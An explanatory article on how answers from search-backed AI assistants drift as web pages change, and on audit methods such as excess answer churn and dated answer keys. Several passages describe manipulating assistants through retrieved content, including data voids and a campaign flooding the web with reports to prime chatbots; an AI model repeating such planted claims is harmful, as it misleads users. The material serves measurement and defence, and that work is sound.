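# How AI assistants that search the web change as the web changes, and how to test for it

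## How an assistant that searches the web can change while its model stays the same

A search-backed assistant is an AI model that looks up web pages when someone asks it a question and bases its answer partly on them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all work this way at least some of the time, and so do the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The model, meaning the trained program that produces the text, stays the same until its company replaces it. Meanwhile, the web changes all day as owners edit and delete pages and new sites appear, and the search service that finds pages for the model changes their order. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question in March and April, usually without any announcement. A test of such an assistant measures the model and the web together, as they were that day.

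### From question to answer

Take an invented question about an invented boat service: "Can I take my dog on the Brennick ferry?"

Before anyone asks a question, a search service sends out crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them, and stores the copies in an index, the collection of pages it can return. The ferry operator has some control over this, because site owners can set rules for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs one crawler for search and another that collects text for training, and an owner can allow either one and block the other. A site that blocks the search crawler drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare link to it may still appear. Changes to the file take effect after about a day. Google's AI features use only pages that qualify for ordinary search results with a text extract, and only from sites that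 take part in those features.

The model first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, Claude searches for things like news, prices and details of organisations that may have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics and coding concepts. In OpenAI's main interface for developers, the model also makes this choice, while OpenAI's specialised search models always search. The answer to the dog question depends on one company's current rules, so the model will probably search. If it doesn't, nothing on the web that day can affect the answer.

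The next step is query rewriting, in which the assistant turns the user's question into its own search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google sends out several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also produces a search for "best herbicides for lawns". ChatGPT may also add a city that it infers from the user's internet connection, or the word "vegan" because of a saved memory. Two people who type the same question can therefore set off different searches, so a tester has to hold location and memory constant before comparing results.

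The search service then matches each query against its index and ranks the results. Google uses its ordinary search ranking for this. Microsoft's Copilot sends a short query to Bing. ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers, so a ranking change at one of them can alter ChatGPT's answers.

The model reads only part of what a search returns. OpenAI caps the text it can work with during a search at 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and developers can adjust how much of the search results reaches the model. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run a small program that filters the results first. A page just below the cutoff can affect the answer only once a page above it disappears. The model can also search more than once. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can open a page, search inside it and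 refine their queries. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and some comparisons take ten or more.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which are an incomplete record of what it consulted. OpenAI cites the most relevant references in the text and provides a separate, often longer, list of all the addresses consulted. Google returns the queries, the web sources and a record of which sources support each passage of a Gemini answer. Microsoft shows the exact Bing query when the user clicks a "Sources" button. Anthropic supplies each result's address, title and date of last update, but encrypts the page text except for quotations of up to 150 characters. A tester who wants to check later what a page contained has to save a copy at the time of the test.

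### What the model learned and what it reads

During training, developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a huge body of text that ends at a cutoff date. A web search doesn't change these parameters. It adds text to the current conversation, and the next user starts without that text. According to OpenAI, a model that can search will typically do so when a question goes beyond its training cutoff.

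A false page that reaches users through search therefore has an effect only while the assistant retrieves it. False text in training data takes longer to affect answers, and its effect is harder to reverse. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns that once web text enters a model's training data, its citations and sources are lost, so readers have nothing to check.

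Most factual answers draw on both trained knowledge and retrieved pages. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues start from the expectation that trained knowledge will carry more weight for famous brands and retrieved pages more weight for obscure ones. A model will have seen few sentences, if any, about the Brennick ferry in training, so the retrieved pages will largely determine its answer. A strange page about the boiling point of water is much less likely to change the answer, because the model will have seen that fact many times. Mixing the two sources also makes it harder to use citations as evidence of where an answer came from, since a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and cite a page that happens to agree.

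### Eight causes of a changed answer

Suppose the assistant used to answer the dog question with "yes" and now answers "no". Any of these could be responsible:

- A fact changed: the operator banned dogs on 1 June and updated its page.
- Someone added or edited a page: a pet-transport firm published an article claiming that the ferry refuses dogs.
- A site blocked or admitted the crawler: the operator's new security filter turns the crawler away, which leaves an old forum thread.
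- The search service rebuilt its ranking or index: the forum thread now sits above the operator's page, though neither has changed.
- The model wrote different queries: it searched for "Brennick ferry cabin pets" and found a rule that covers only cabins.
- The provider updated the model: the new one treats "dogs by arrangement" as a no, and the old one treated it as a yes.
- The provider made a targeted correction: after complaints about travel advice, it excluded a site that had supported the "yes".
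- The output varied by chance: models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same pages can yield a different answer on the next try.

Several of these have well-documented real examples. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a new site about political candidates. Its founder wanted chatbots to read it, and ChatGPT and Copilot now cite its pages. Ballotpedia, an established election reference site, once blocked ChatGPT by accident. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that lets owners remove a site from its AI search features without affecting the site's ordinary ranking. Google has also made targeted corrections to its early AI summaries. According to its account, quoted by 9to5Google, it limited the use of user-generated content where it could mislead and restricted the kinds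 of query that would produce a summary.

Two causes can also act at once. OpenAI shut down its older preview search models on 23 July 2026 and let developers move either to a newer model that still searches before every answer or to a search tool that the model may or may not use. A service that switched to the tool changed both its model and its rule for when to search. Some causes also look the same from outside. If a forum vanishes from the results overnight, an outsider can rarely tell whether the provider targeted it or a general ranking update pushed it down.

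### Snapshots, drift and unreliable pages

Comparing an assistant at two dates means comparing two snapshots, each made up of the assistant and the exact collection of pages it could reach at that moment. Outsiders cannot capture a full snapshot of a commercial service because they cannot copy its whole index. OpenAI lets developers turn off live access so that the search tool uses only cached and indexed pages, but the index can still change.

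Drift is a change over time in how a deployed assistant answers the same questions, beyond its ordinary variation. The term covers both improvements, such as reflecting a new law, and errors, such as repeating a lie. Researchers separately measure source turnover, in which the pages an assistant cites for the same question are replaced over time, because every citation can change while the answer stays the same.

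Search results are much easier to change when the subject is a data void, meaning that few or no reliable pages exist on it and search services return whatever anyone publishes there. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from services that generate a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone with a new website and a little skill in search marketing could reach the first page fairly easily.

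Voids can open and close over time. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours, before much reliable reporting existed, manipulators worked to tie the town and the gunman to the word "Antifa", and Golebiewski and boyd describe how this influenced the first page of results. A user of a search-backed assistant can reach a void without typing the obscure phrase, because query rewriting can produce it from a question about a well-covered subject.

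Flooding is the coordinated publication of many pages that push the same claims. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2026 case in which a site posing as an American think tank published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute traced the site to an advertising firm working, through subcontracts, for the Israeli government. Publishing many pages does not by itself show that any assistant's answers changed.

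The exposure rate is the share of answers for which the assistant retrieved at least one unreliable page on the point asked. The adoption rate is the share of those exposed answers that repeat the unreliable page's claim as true. An answer that mentions the claim in order to reject it counts as exposed and does not count as adopted. Say a tester collects 200 answers about the ferry, the pet-transport firm's false article turns up among the retrieved pages for 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 repeat its claim. Exposure is 50/200, or 25%, and adoption is 10/50, or 20%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers that retrieved the article and passed its claim on:

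$$0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.05$$

A second assistant with 5% exposure and 100% adoption misleads just as many people but needs a different fix. It seldom retrieves the article but repeats its claims every time it does, whereas the first assistant retrieves the article often and usually doesn't repeat its claims. A tester who counts only the pages cited in the text, not the full list of sources, will tend to underestimate exposure, because a model can read a page without citing it.

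### Wanted and unwanted change

Much of this change is the reason for having search. An assistant whose answers never changed would soon recommend closed restaurants and name former ministers as current ones. If a test counted every changed answer as a fault, an assistant with search switched off would score best.

An assistant's answer should change when the fact has changed, or when better evidence has corrected an old error. It should not change when the fact and the reliable evidence about it have stayed the same. An answer can also be wrong because it has not changed, as when the operator bans dogs and the assistant keeps saying they are allowed.

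Whether someone intended a change to the web is a poor guide to whether the assistant's answer has become worse. When the operator deliberately rewrites the pets page, the assistant's answer should change to match. The security filter that blocks the crawler degrades the answer, even though nobody may have planned to block it. Changes are harder to judge when a question has no settled answer. If someone asks which ferry is best for dogs, there is no fact to check a new answer against, and a tester may be able to judge only whether its sources have become better or worse.

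### One question, three causes

A tester could ask the dog question ten times on 1 May and ten times on 5 June, each time saving the queries, the full list of sources and a copy of every page listed. A user who asks once on each date and gets "yes" and then "no" cannot tell which of the following happened.

In the first version, the operator has banned dogs, and all ten answers change from yes to no. The queries look much as they did in May and the operator's page is still on every list, but the saved June copy of the page has a paragraph about animals that the May copy lacks. A phone call to the ferry office confirms the ban, so the assistant was right to change its answer.

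Now suppose the operator still welcomes dogs but has installed the security filter. Again all ten answers switch to no. The operator's page has dropped off every list, and the answers rely on a forum thread from years ago, when the ferry did refuse dogs. The tester opens the operator's page in an ordinary browser and finds the same text as in May. The model may be summarising the thread accurately, but it can't access the operator's page, which is the better source.

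In the last version, nothing has changed. The operator's page reads "Dogs travel on the open deck only", and the model sometimes summarizes this as a yes and sometimes as a no. The tester counts seven yeses and three noes in May, and the same in June, from the same pages. If those are the true proportions and the answers are independent, a user who asks once in May and once in June has about a one in five chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a yes turn into a no.

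## Telling a change caused by the web from ordinary variation

The ferry assistant that says "yes" to the dog question seven times in ten will give two different answers 42% of the time when asked twice, counting switches in either direction. If a tester asks 100 questions like this one once before an index update and once after it, about 42 answers will differ even if the update had no effect. The tester could truthfully report that 42% of answers changed after the update, and most readers would wrongly blame the update.

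Real services vary on a similar scale. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners. They sent each question to each service 50 times from each of two countries. Two answers from the same service to the same question listed different first items 32% of the time. Answers collected further apart in time were no less similar, so changes to the web during the test do not explain the disagreement. Even when ChatGPT used the same search query and cited the same sites, its answers differed somewhat.

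Even a model set to choose the most likely next word every time can give different answers to the same question. *Phantom Gains* (2026) scored an unchanged model twice on 200 maths problems with this setting. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of this variation came from the way the server processed requests in batches. In a direct test of that explanation, running the requests one at a time cut the number of answers that switched between right and wrong from 16 to 4.

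Search adds variation of its own. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, reports that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, especially in smaller communities, even when the answers read similarly. Testers can't eliminate all of this variation, so they have to measure and subtract it.

### Subtracting the ordinary disagreement

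*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) describes a method for telling a change caused by the web from ordinary variation, called the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. The tester chooses the questions without looking at the answers that either snapshot produces, and fixes the model, the prompt and every setting that the provider exposes. The assistant then answers each question twice with the old snapshot and twice with the new one, in separate sessions so that no answer can influence another. The tester keeps every answer, including "unknown", because asking again whenever an answer looks odd would distort the record of how much the assistant's answers normally vary.

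This gives four answers per question: $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the old snapshot, $B_1$ and $B_2$ from the new one. Let $k$ be 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. Agreement within snapshots is

$$w = \frac{k(A_1,A_2) + k(B_1,B_2)}{2}$$

and agreement across snapshots is

$$c = \frac{k(A_1,B_1) + k(A_1,B_2) + k(A_2,B_1) + k(A_2,B_2)}{4}$$

Excess answer churn is the average of $w - c$ over all the questions. This equals the disagreement between answers from different snapshots minus the disagreement between repeated answers from the same snapshot. Measuring it requires at least two answers per snapshot, because a single answer compared with itself always agrees.

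The dog question could produce any of these scores:

| Old snapshot | New snapshot | $w$ | $c$ | $w - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | no, no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes | yes, no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| yes, no | yes, no | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average has to include negative scores, because rounding them up to zero would show churn in an assistant that had none. By luck alone, the assistant that says yes 70% of the time on both dates will give two yeses on one date and two noes on the other in 8.8% of tests, for a score of 1. It will give one yes and one no on both dates in 17.6% of tests, for a score of −0.5. These scores cancel exactly in the average, so the expected score is zero.

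Excess churn is a gap in agreement, not the share of questions whose answers changed. The expected score for a question depends on the square of the shift in the assistant's chance of saying yes, so a drop from 70% to 20% gives 0.25, while a drop from 70% to 60% gives only 0.01. The audit is therefore good at finding answers that have switched but poor at finding a slight shift in the same direction across many questions. Detecting that kind of bias would need a different measure, such as the share of yes answers on each date.

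Other researchers have used the same subtraction for related problems. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied it to services that sell access to Meta's Llama models, and found that the output of 11 of the 31 services differed measurably from that of the models Meta had released. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used it to compare ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that switching service changed the answers more than asking the same service again.

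### Enlarging the index

Ning and Li tried the audit on a system they could keep fixed. They took 400 items from Natural Questions, a public set of questions people typed into Google, without filtering them by topic or difficulty. The pages came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, in an index already split into seven parts. The old snapshot could search one part and the new one could search all seven. They also ran the questions with three parts and with no search.

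Everything else stayed the same. The system searched for the user's exact words, took the top eight documents, and passed up to 1,200 characters of each to the model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The model had no tools, so it couldn't rewrite the query or search again. Ning and Li ran every search twice to check that it returned identical text, then saved that text and used it for both answers. Differences between the repeated answers therefore measure only the model's own variation.

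They compared the answers in two ways. The first, exact matching, counts two answers as the same if they are identical after a standard clean-up of formatting. This is simple and leaves no room for opinion, but it treats "Polly Walker" and "The actress is Polly Walker" as different answers. The second compares meaning, with an AI judge deciding whether two answers give the same fact.

Ning and Li hid the source of each answer from the judge, because a judge who knew which answers came from the enlarged index might look for differences between them and the others. The judge saw the question and its eight answers (two from each of the four conditions), but not the documents the model had read or the correct answer. The judge compared all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers loaded the answer key only after saving these judgments.

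The judge was itself a DeepSeek model, so an OpenAI model repeated the judging on 50 questions as a check. The two judges agreed on 95.7% of pairs, and excess churn on those 50 questions was 9.5 points with the original judge and 11.0 with the other. No people checked the judgments, so both judges could still be making the same mistakes. A tester who compares answers from different months should judge all of them together, with one version of the judge. As *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains, a new version can shift every score by the same amount or reverse the order of some items, and either effect could be mistaken for a change in the assistant.

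### The size of the effect

On the 400 questions, answers from different snapshots disagreed in meaning 21.125% of the time, compared with 10.875% for answers from the same snapshot. The difference, 10.25 percentage points, is the excess churn. A tester who asked each question once before the web changed and once after would probably have seen about 21% disagreement, roughly half of it ordinary variation.

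Ning and Li repeated the test on 200 items from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the results for both sets. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| Questions | Comparison | Disagreement across snapshots | Disagreement within snapshots | Excess churn (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Meaning | 21.125% | 10.875% | 10.25 | −1.5 |
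| Natural Questions | Exact match | 81.19% | 74.75% | 6.44 | −1.5 |
| TriviaQA | Meaning | 5.375% | 3.25% | 2.125 | +1.25 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 38.5% | 35.5% | 3.0 | +1.25 |

On Natural Questions, three-quarters of the repeated pairs failed to match exactly even when both answers came from the same snapshot, mostly because the model had phrased the same fact differently. Exact matching also showed less excess churn than the meaning-based comparison, because so many pairs already failed to match that a new index could add little disagreement.

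Ning and Li used a bootstrap to estimate how much the excess churn of 10.25 points might depend on the particular questions. They drew 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculated the excess churn. They did this 50,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 7.2 to 13.4 points. Each draw took a whole question with all its answers and judgments, because eight answers to one question about a *Star Wars* ship provide much less information than single answers to eight different questions. Treating them as independent would make the range too narrow. Natural Questions met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance, which were at least 3 points of churn under exact matching and a lower bound above zero for both comparisons.

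The TriviaQA effect is much smaller, and its 95% range under exact matching extends down to zero. One plausible reason is that the model had already learned more of these answers in training, so new pages were less likely to change its responses. Without search, its answers matched the reference 68% of the time on TriviaQA and only 18% on Natural Questions.

Ning and Li later ran 100 of the Natural Questions items through a second model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found 8.75 points of excess churn in meaning, with a range of 4.0 to 14.25. This makes it less likely that the result was specific to one model. But both models come from the same company, and the researchers accessed them through different interfaces, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model.

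### How accuracy hides changed answers

With V4-Pro, accuracy rose by 3 points. With V4-Flash it fell by 1.5 on one question set and rose by 1.25 on the other. All three tests showed positive excess churn in meaning, and nobody watching accuracy alone would have suspected that so many answers had moved. An invented set of ferry questions shows how this happens:

| Question | Before | After | Correct answer | Effect on score |
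|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are dogs allowed? | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |
| Is there a Sunday sailing? | No | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| How long is the crossing? | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Can I bring a bicycle? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Which pier does it leave from? | North | North | North | 0 |

The assistant scores three out of five both times, even though three of its answers changed. The changes to the dog and Sunday answers cancel out in the score because one became right and the other became wrong. The change to the crossing time doesn't affect the score because both the old and new answers are wrong, but the new error could still make someone miss a train.

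Ning and Li's data show the same pattern. They paired each answer from the small index with one from the large index, making 800 comparisons. In 46 of them the answer stopped matching the reference, and in 34 it started to match, for a net loss of 12, or 1.5 points. In another 155, the two answers differed but neither matched the reference.

Researchers who study model updates already count such losses separately. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and divides the number of flips by the number of all cases tested. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) points out that a rate based only on initially correct answers measures something else and needs its own label. Ning and Li's 46 losses are under 6% of all 800 comparisons, but more than a third of the about 133 answers that initially matched the reference.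 Part of that loss is ordinary variation, which these counts do not subtract, and part may be correct answers that the model phrased too differently to match.

### Stable reversals

The average also doesn't show which questions changed. Ning and Li looked for questions on which both old answers agreed, both new answers agreed, and neither old answer agreed with either new one. They found 40 of these stable reversals among the 400 Natural Questions items, 5 among the 200 TriviaQA items, and 6 among the 100 items given to V4-Pro. Each reversal has the maximum score of 1, so the 40 in Natural Questions account for 10 of the 10.25 points, while most answers stayed the same.

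The answers stayed the same although most of the pages behind them had been replaced. On average, the old and new lists of eight documents shared just over one, and for more than a quarter of the questions they shared none. A change in the pages that a commercial service cites is therefore weak evidence that its answer has changed.

For 35 of the 40 reversals, none of the four answers matched the reference, so accuracy could not register the change. The individual cases also show why a reversal needs a human reader:

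- Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model named the *Devastator* with the small index and the *Executor* with the large one. The *Executor* is a different ship, and the answer no longer matched the reference.
- Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, it went from "unknown" to Polly Walker, which is correct.
- Asked for the top three horses in the Grand National, with no year given, it switched from the 2013 race to the 2019 race. Either could be a fair reading of the question.

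Two repeats are weak evidence that any one answer is stable. The ferry assistant with the 70/30 split would produce a false stable reversal in 8.8% of tests, even though it hadn't changed. A few of the 40 reversals on the list may therefore be due to chance. Ning and Li also devised this measure only after completing their main analysis. The average is safer because the negative scores offset the false alarms. The list of reversals is most useful for choosing which questions to ask again.

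How many more times to ask depends on how close the competing answers are. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how often a small sample of answers identifies the item that a service most often puts first. When that item led its nearest rival by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always identified it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. A tester with a fixed number of runs should use them on more questions to learn whether an update changed the assistant, and on more repeats of the question about dogs to learn whether the update changed that answer.

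### What the experiment leaves open

Ning and Li only added pages to a frozen collection, whereas on the live web owners also edit and delete pages, and the facts themselves change. They also added the seven parts in one fixed order, so a different set of added pages might have produced more or less churn. A sevenfold expansion is probably a bigger change than most weekly updates, so the 10.25 points should not be taken as an estimate of how much an assistant drifts in a week or a month.

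The system also searched once per question, using the user's own words. A commercial assistant may write several queries, read the results and search again, which could correct a bad first result or make it worse. Each repeat of a test on such a service has to include a new search. If the tester saved one set of results for each date, as Ning and Li did, ordinary variation in the search would look like an effect of the update. The baseline will usually be higher on a live service, so the tester will need more questions to distinguish an effect of the update from ordinary variation.

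The search system was also not well tuned. On both question sets, the model was more accurate without search than with an index of any size. A system with better retrieval might change its answers less often, or more often for good reasons.

The audit can attribute a change to the web only if nothing else has changed. Ning and Li could ensure this, but an outsider usually can't, because a provider may replace the model in the same week. If the service provides the probabilities of the words it generates, a tester can check for an unannounced model change with the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The tester requests a single word fragment many times on two occasions and compares the average probabilities.

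Finally, excess churn counts both wanted and unwanted changes, so a correct report of a new ban on dogs would add to it. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) deal with this by deciding beforehand how each change to the documents should affect the answer. Reformatting an irrelevant document should leave the answer unchanged, updating a figure should update the answer, and removing the evidence should make the system answer that it doesn't know. Across five datasets, their test systems broke these rules in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases. The method works when the tester controls the documents. On the live web, someone has to find out the correct answer for each date and update the answer key to match.

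### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Many of these precautions address mistakes exposed by an earlier argument about models without web search. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse took the paper as proof.

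In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers tested were prime, so "yes" was always correct. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version worked through the divisions. The usual guess had changed between versions, and this looked like a collapse in ability because the original test included only primes.

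A balanced test would have misled people in the opposite direction, because accuracy would have stayed level while every answer changed. With 500 primes and 500 composites, a model scores 50% whether it always says "prime" or always says "composite". Excess churn would have been close to its maximum on either set of numbers, so a tester who measured it could have reported a large change in behaviour without claiming that the model had lost an ability.

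The programming result had a similar flaw. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running as submitted, and the original test did not check whether the code underneath was right. In a longer version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%. The users who complained still had a real problem, because the marks stopped their software from running the model's output directly. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

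The longer version also contained an early form of the audit's central step. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked each version the same questions twice, and the two answers differed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Subtracting the average of those two figures leaves about 22 percentage points that ordinary variation cannot explain. This finding is much stronger than the one about prime numbers, but it received far less attention.

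*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this kind of check routine by first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. In one set of tests of 40 model set-ups, the 95% range for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two, the number expected by chance. Before an audit, a tester can do the same by taking four answers per question from one snapshot and splitting them into two groups, as if they came from different snapshots.

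Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimated change. The smallest detectable change, calculated from the ranges that Ning and Li published, is roughly 4.5 points for their Natural Questions test and 3 points for TriviaQA. Their TriviaQA estimate of 2.125 points is smaller than that, so a repeat of the same test could easily miss an effect of that size. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

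## Building tests whose correct answers change with the date

If the operator of the Brennick ferry bans dogs from 1 June, the correct answer to "Can I take my dog?" changes from yes to no on that date. A tester who keeps using the May answer key will then mark the correct answer wrong and accept the outdated one. Excess answer churn can show that the assistant's answer has changed, but to find out whether the new answer is correct, the tester needs a key that lists the correct answer for each date.

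### Writing the key

A dated key lists every answer that has been correct during the test, with the first and last day on which it was correct. Part of an invented key for the ferry might look like this:

| Question | How often the answer changes | Correct answer | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the ferry start running? | Never | 1962 | Start of test | No end |
| Can I take my dog? | Every few years | Yes | Start of test | 31 May |
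| Can I take my dog? | Every few years | No | 1 June | Open |
| What does a dog ticket cost? | Yearly | £4 | Start of test | 31 May |
| What does a dog ticket cost? | Yearly | There is no dog ticket | 1 June | Open |
| When does the last boat leave today? | Daily | See that day's timetable | Each day | Each day |
| Who will run the route from 2028? | Once | Nobody knows yet | Start of test | Day of the award |

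The tester uses the second column to decide how often to check the key itself, but the pace of change can vary. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and by whether that pace is fixed or depends on the circumstances. The last boat might leave at the same time for months, then at a different time every day during a week of storms. A tester who checks the timetable once a month would have the wrong key for that week.

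*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models on rules that a later document replaces from a stated date, with the old rule still correct for the period before it. Suppose the ferry operator announces on 10 May that the ban will start on 1 June. On 20 May, the correct answer is yes for the coming weekend and no for July. The answer key therefore has to cover both the date the question is about and the date the tester asks it. It should also give the date a reliable page first reported the change, because no assistant could have found it by searching before then. If the operator instead starts the ban on 1 June but only updates its website on 4 June, the tester has to decide beforehand how to treat answers from the days in between. Leaving them out is probably fairest.

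The ticket question has a false premise from June onwards, since it assumes that dogs can still travel. The assistant should correct the assumption, because replying "£4" could leave someone stranded at the pier. The same question was reasonable in May, so false-premise questions need dates too. The question about 2028 has no answer until somebody awards the contract. Until then, it can catch an assistant that presents a rumour or a bid as a decision.

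Test writers can avoid this upkeep by putting the date into the question. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a set of 600 search tasks about images, does this whenever an answer may change, so that later events can't alter the intended answer. For example, the answer to "Could dogs travel on the Brennick ferry in May?" will stay the same. But people mostly ask "Can I take my dog?" and expect the assistant to work out that they mean now. A test made up only of dated questions wouldn't catch an assistant that answers the undated version from an old page.

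The test also needs questions whose answers stay the same. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, records both the old and new answers and uses the administrative units that the reform left unchanged as controls. Without these controls, an assistant that assumed everything had changed could score very well.

### Current, outdated, false or withheld

Marking answers as right or wrong discards most of what a dated key can show. Four labels work better:

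- **Current:** the answer is correct for the date in question.
- **Outdated:** the answer used to be correct, but its period has ended.
- **False:** the answer has not been correct at any time in the key.
- **Withheld:** the assistant declines to answer or says it could not find out.

Withholding is correct for the question about 2028 but counts as a failure for the question about dogs. An answer such as "dogs could travel until May, but not since 1 June" counts as current, because it mentions the old rule only to say that the rule has ended.

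In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, the correct answers to 30 change over three months. The assistant gets 150 of the 170 unchanged questions right. It answers all 30 changed questions, giving 12 current answers, 15 outdated ones and 3 that are wrong for other reasons.

| Answers | Number | Right by the old key | Right by the current key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged question, right | 150 | 150 | 150 |
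| Unchanged question, wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed question, current | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Changed question, outdated | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Changed question, false | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 165 (82.5%) | 162 (81%) |

The old key marks all 15 outdated answers right and all 12 current ones wrong. The two totals are close only because these numbers happen to be similar, so a tester who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that the old key was still good enough.

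The damage is clearer with a second assistant. Suppose it gets 137 of the unchanged questions right, and gives current answers to 25 of the changed ones and outdated answers to the other 5. It also scores 162 (81%) by the current key, but 142 (71%) by the old one. A tester using the old key would prefer the first assistant by more than 11 points, although the two are equally accurate and the second keeps up with changes much better.

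Even the total score under the current key doesn't show that difference, so the tester should report changed and unchanged questions separately. The first assistant is right on 88% of the unchanged questions and 40% of the changed ones. The 40% is based on only 30 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. Narrowing that to roughly 10 points either way would take about 90 questions whose answers have changed. If 15% of answers change in three months, the tester would have to write about 600 questions to get that many, or include more questions whose answers change quickly. Including more of those would mean the overall score no longer reflects an ordinary mix of questions, which is another reason to report the groups separately.

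The answer format also affects a test's results. *Time Present and Time Past* describes evolveQA, a 2025 test with questions drawn from dated reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often picked the current answer from a list of options but gave the outdated one when they had to write it themselves. Users read answers that the assistant writes itself, so a multiple-choice test will probably make it look more up to date than it is.

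### From dated news to the live web

Most of these ideas are older than today's search-backed assistants. StreamingQA (2022) used fourteen years of dated news to compare models answering from trained knowledge alone with models that could look things up. An archive like this lets a tester ask a question as of any day it covers, but not as of any later day. RealTime QA (2023) and FreshQA (2024) updated their questions regularly, and FreshQA sorted them by how often the answers change. Such tests stay current only while someone keeps updating them. EvolvingQA (2024) scored outdated answers separately and included unchanged facts, as *ViAdminShift* now does.

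Researchers still use FreshQA, but a score on it means little without the test conditions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini used the same basic method of answering FreshQA questions in four conditions, and its scores ranged from 38.8% to 61.2%.

By 2026, test writers also had to deal with questions that models could answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined BrowseComp, a 2025 test for search agents, which are assistants that run long series of searches on their own. With search switched off, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. With search on, more than half of the agents' queries came from their own guesses and not from anything they had read. A high score on BrowseComp may therefore show that an agent can confirm its own guesses.

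*LiveBrowseComp* replaces these with 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the test was built. Human writers started from feeds of recent events such as film releases, sports matches, earthquakes and software flaws. They left out famous events because a model can pick those up within days through updates. Reviewers then looked for older pages that contained the same facts, and dropped any question that a searcher could answer without recent information.

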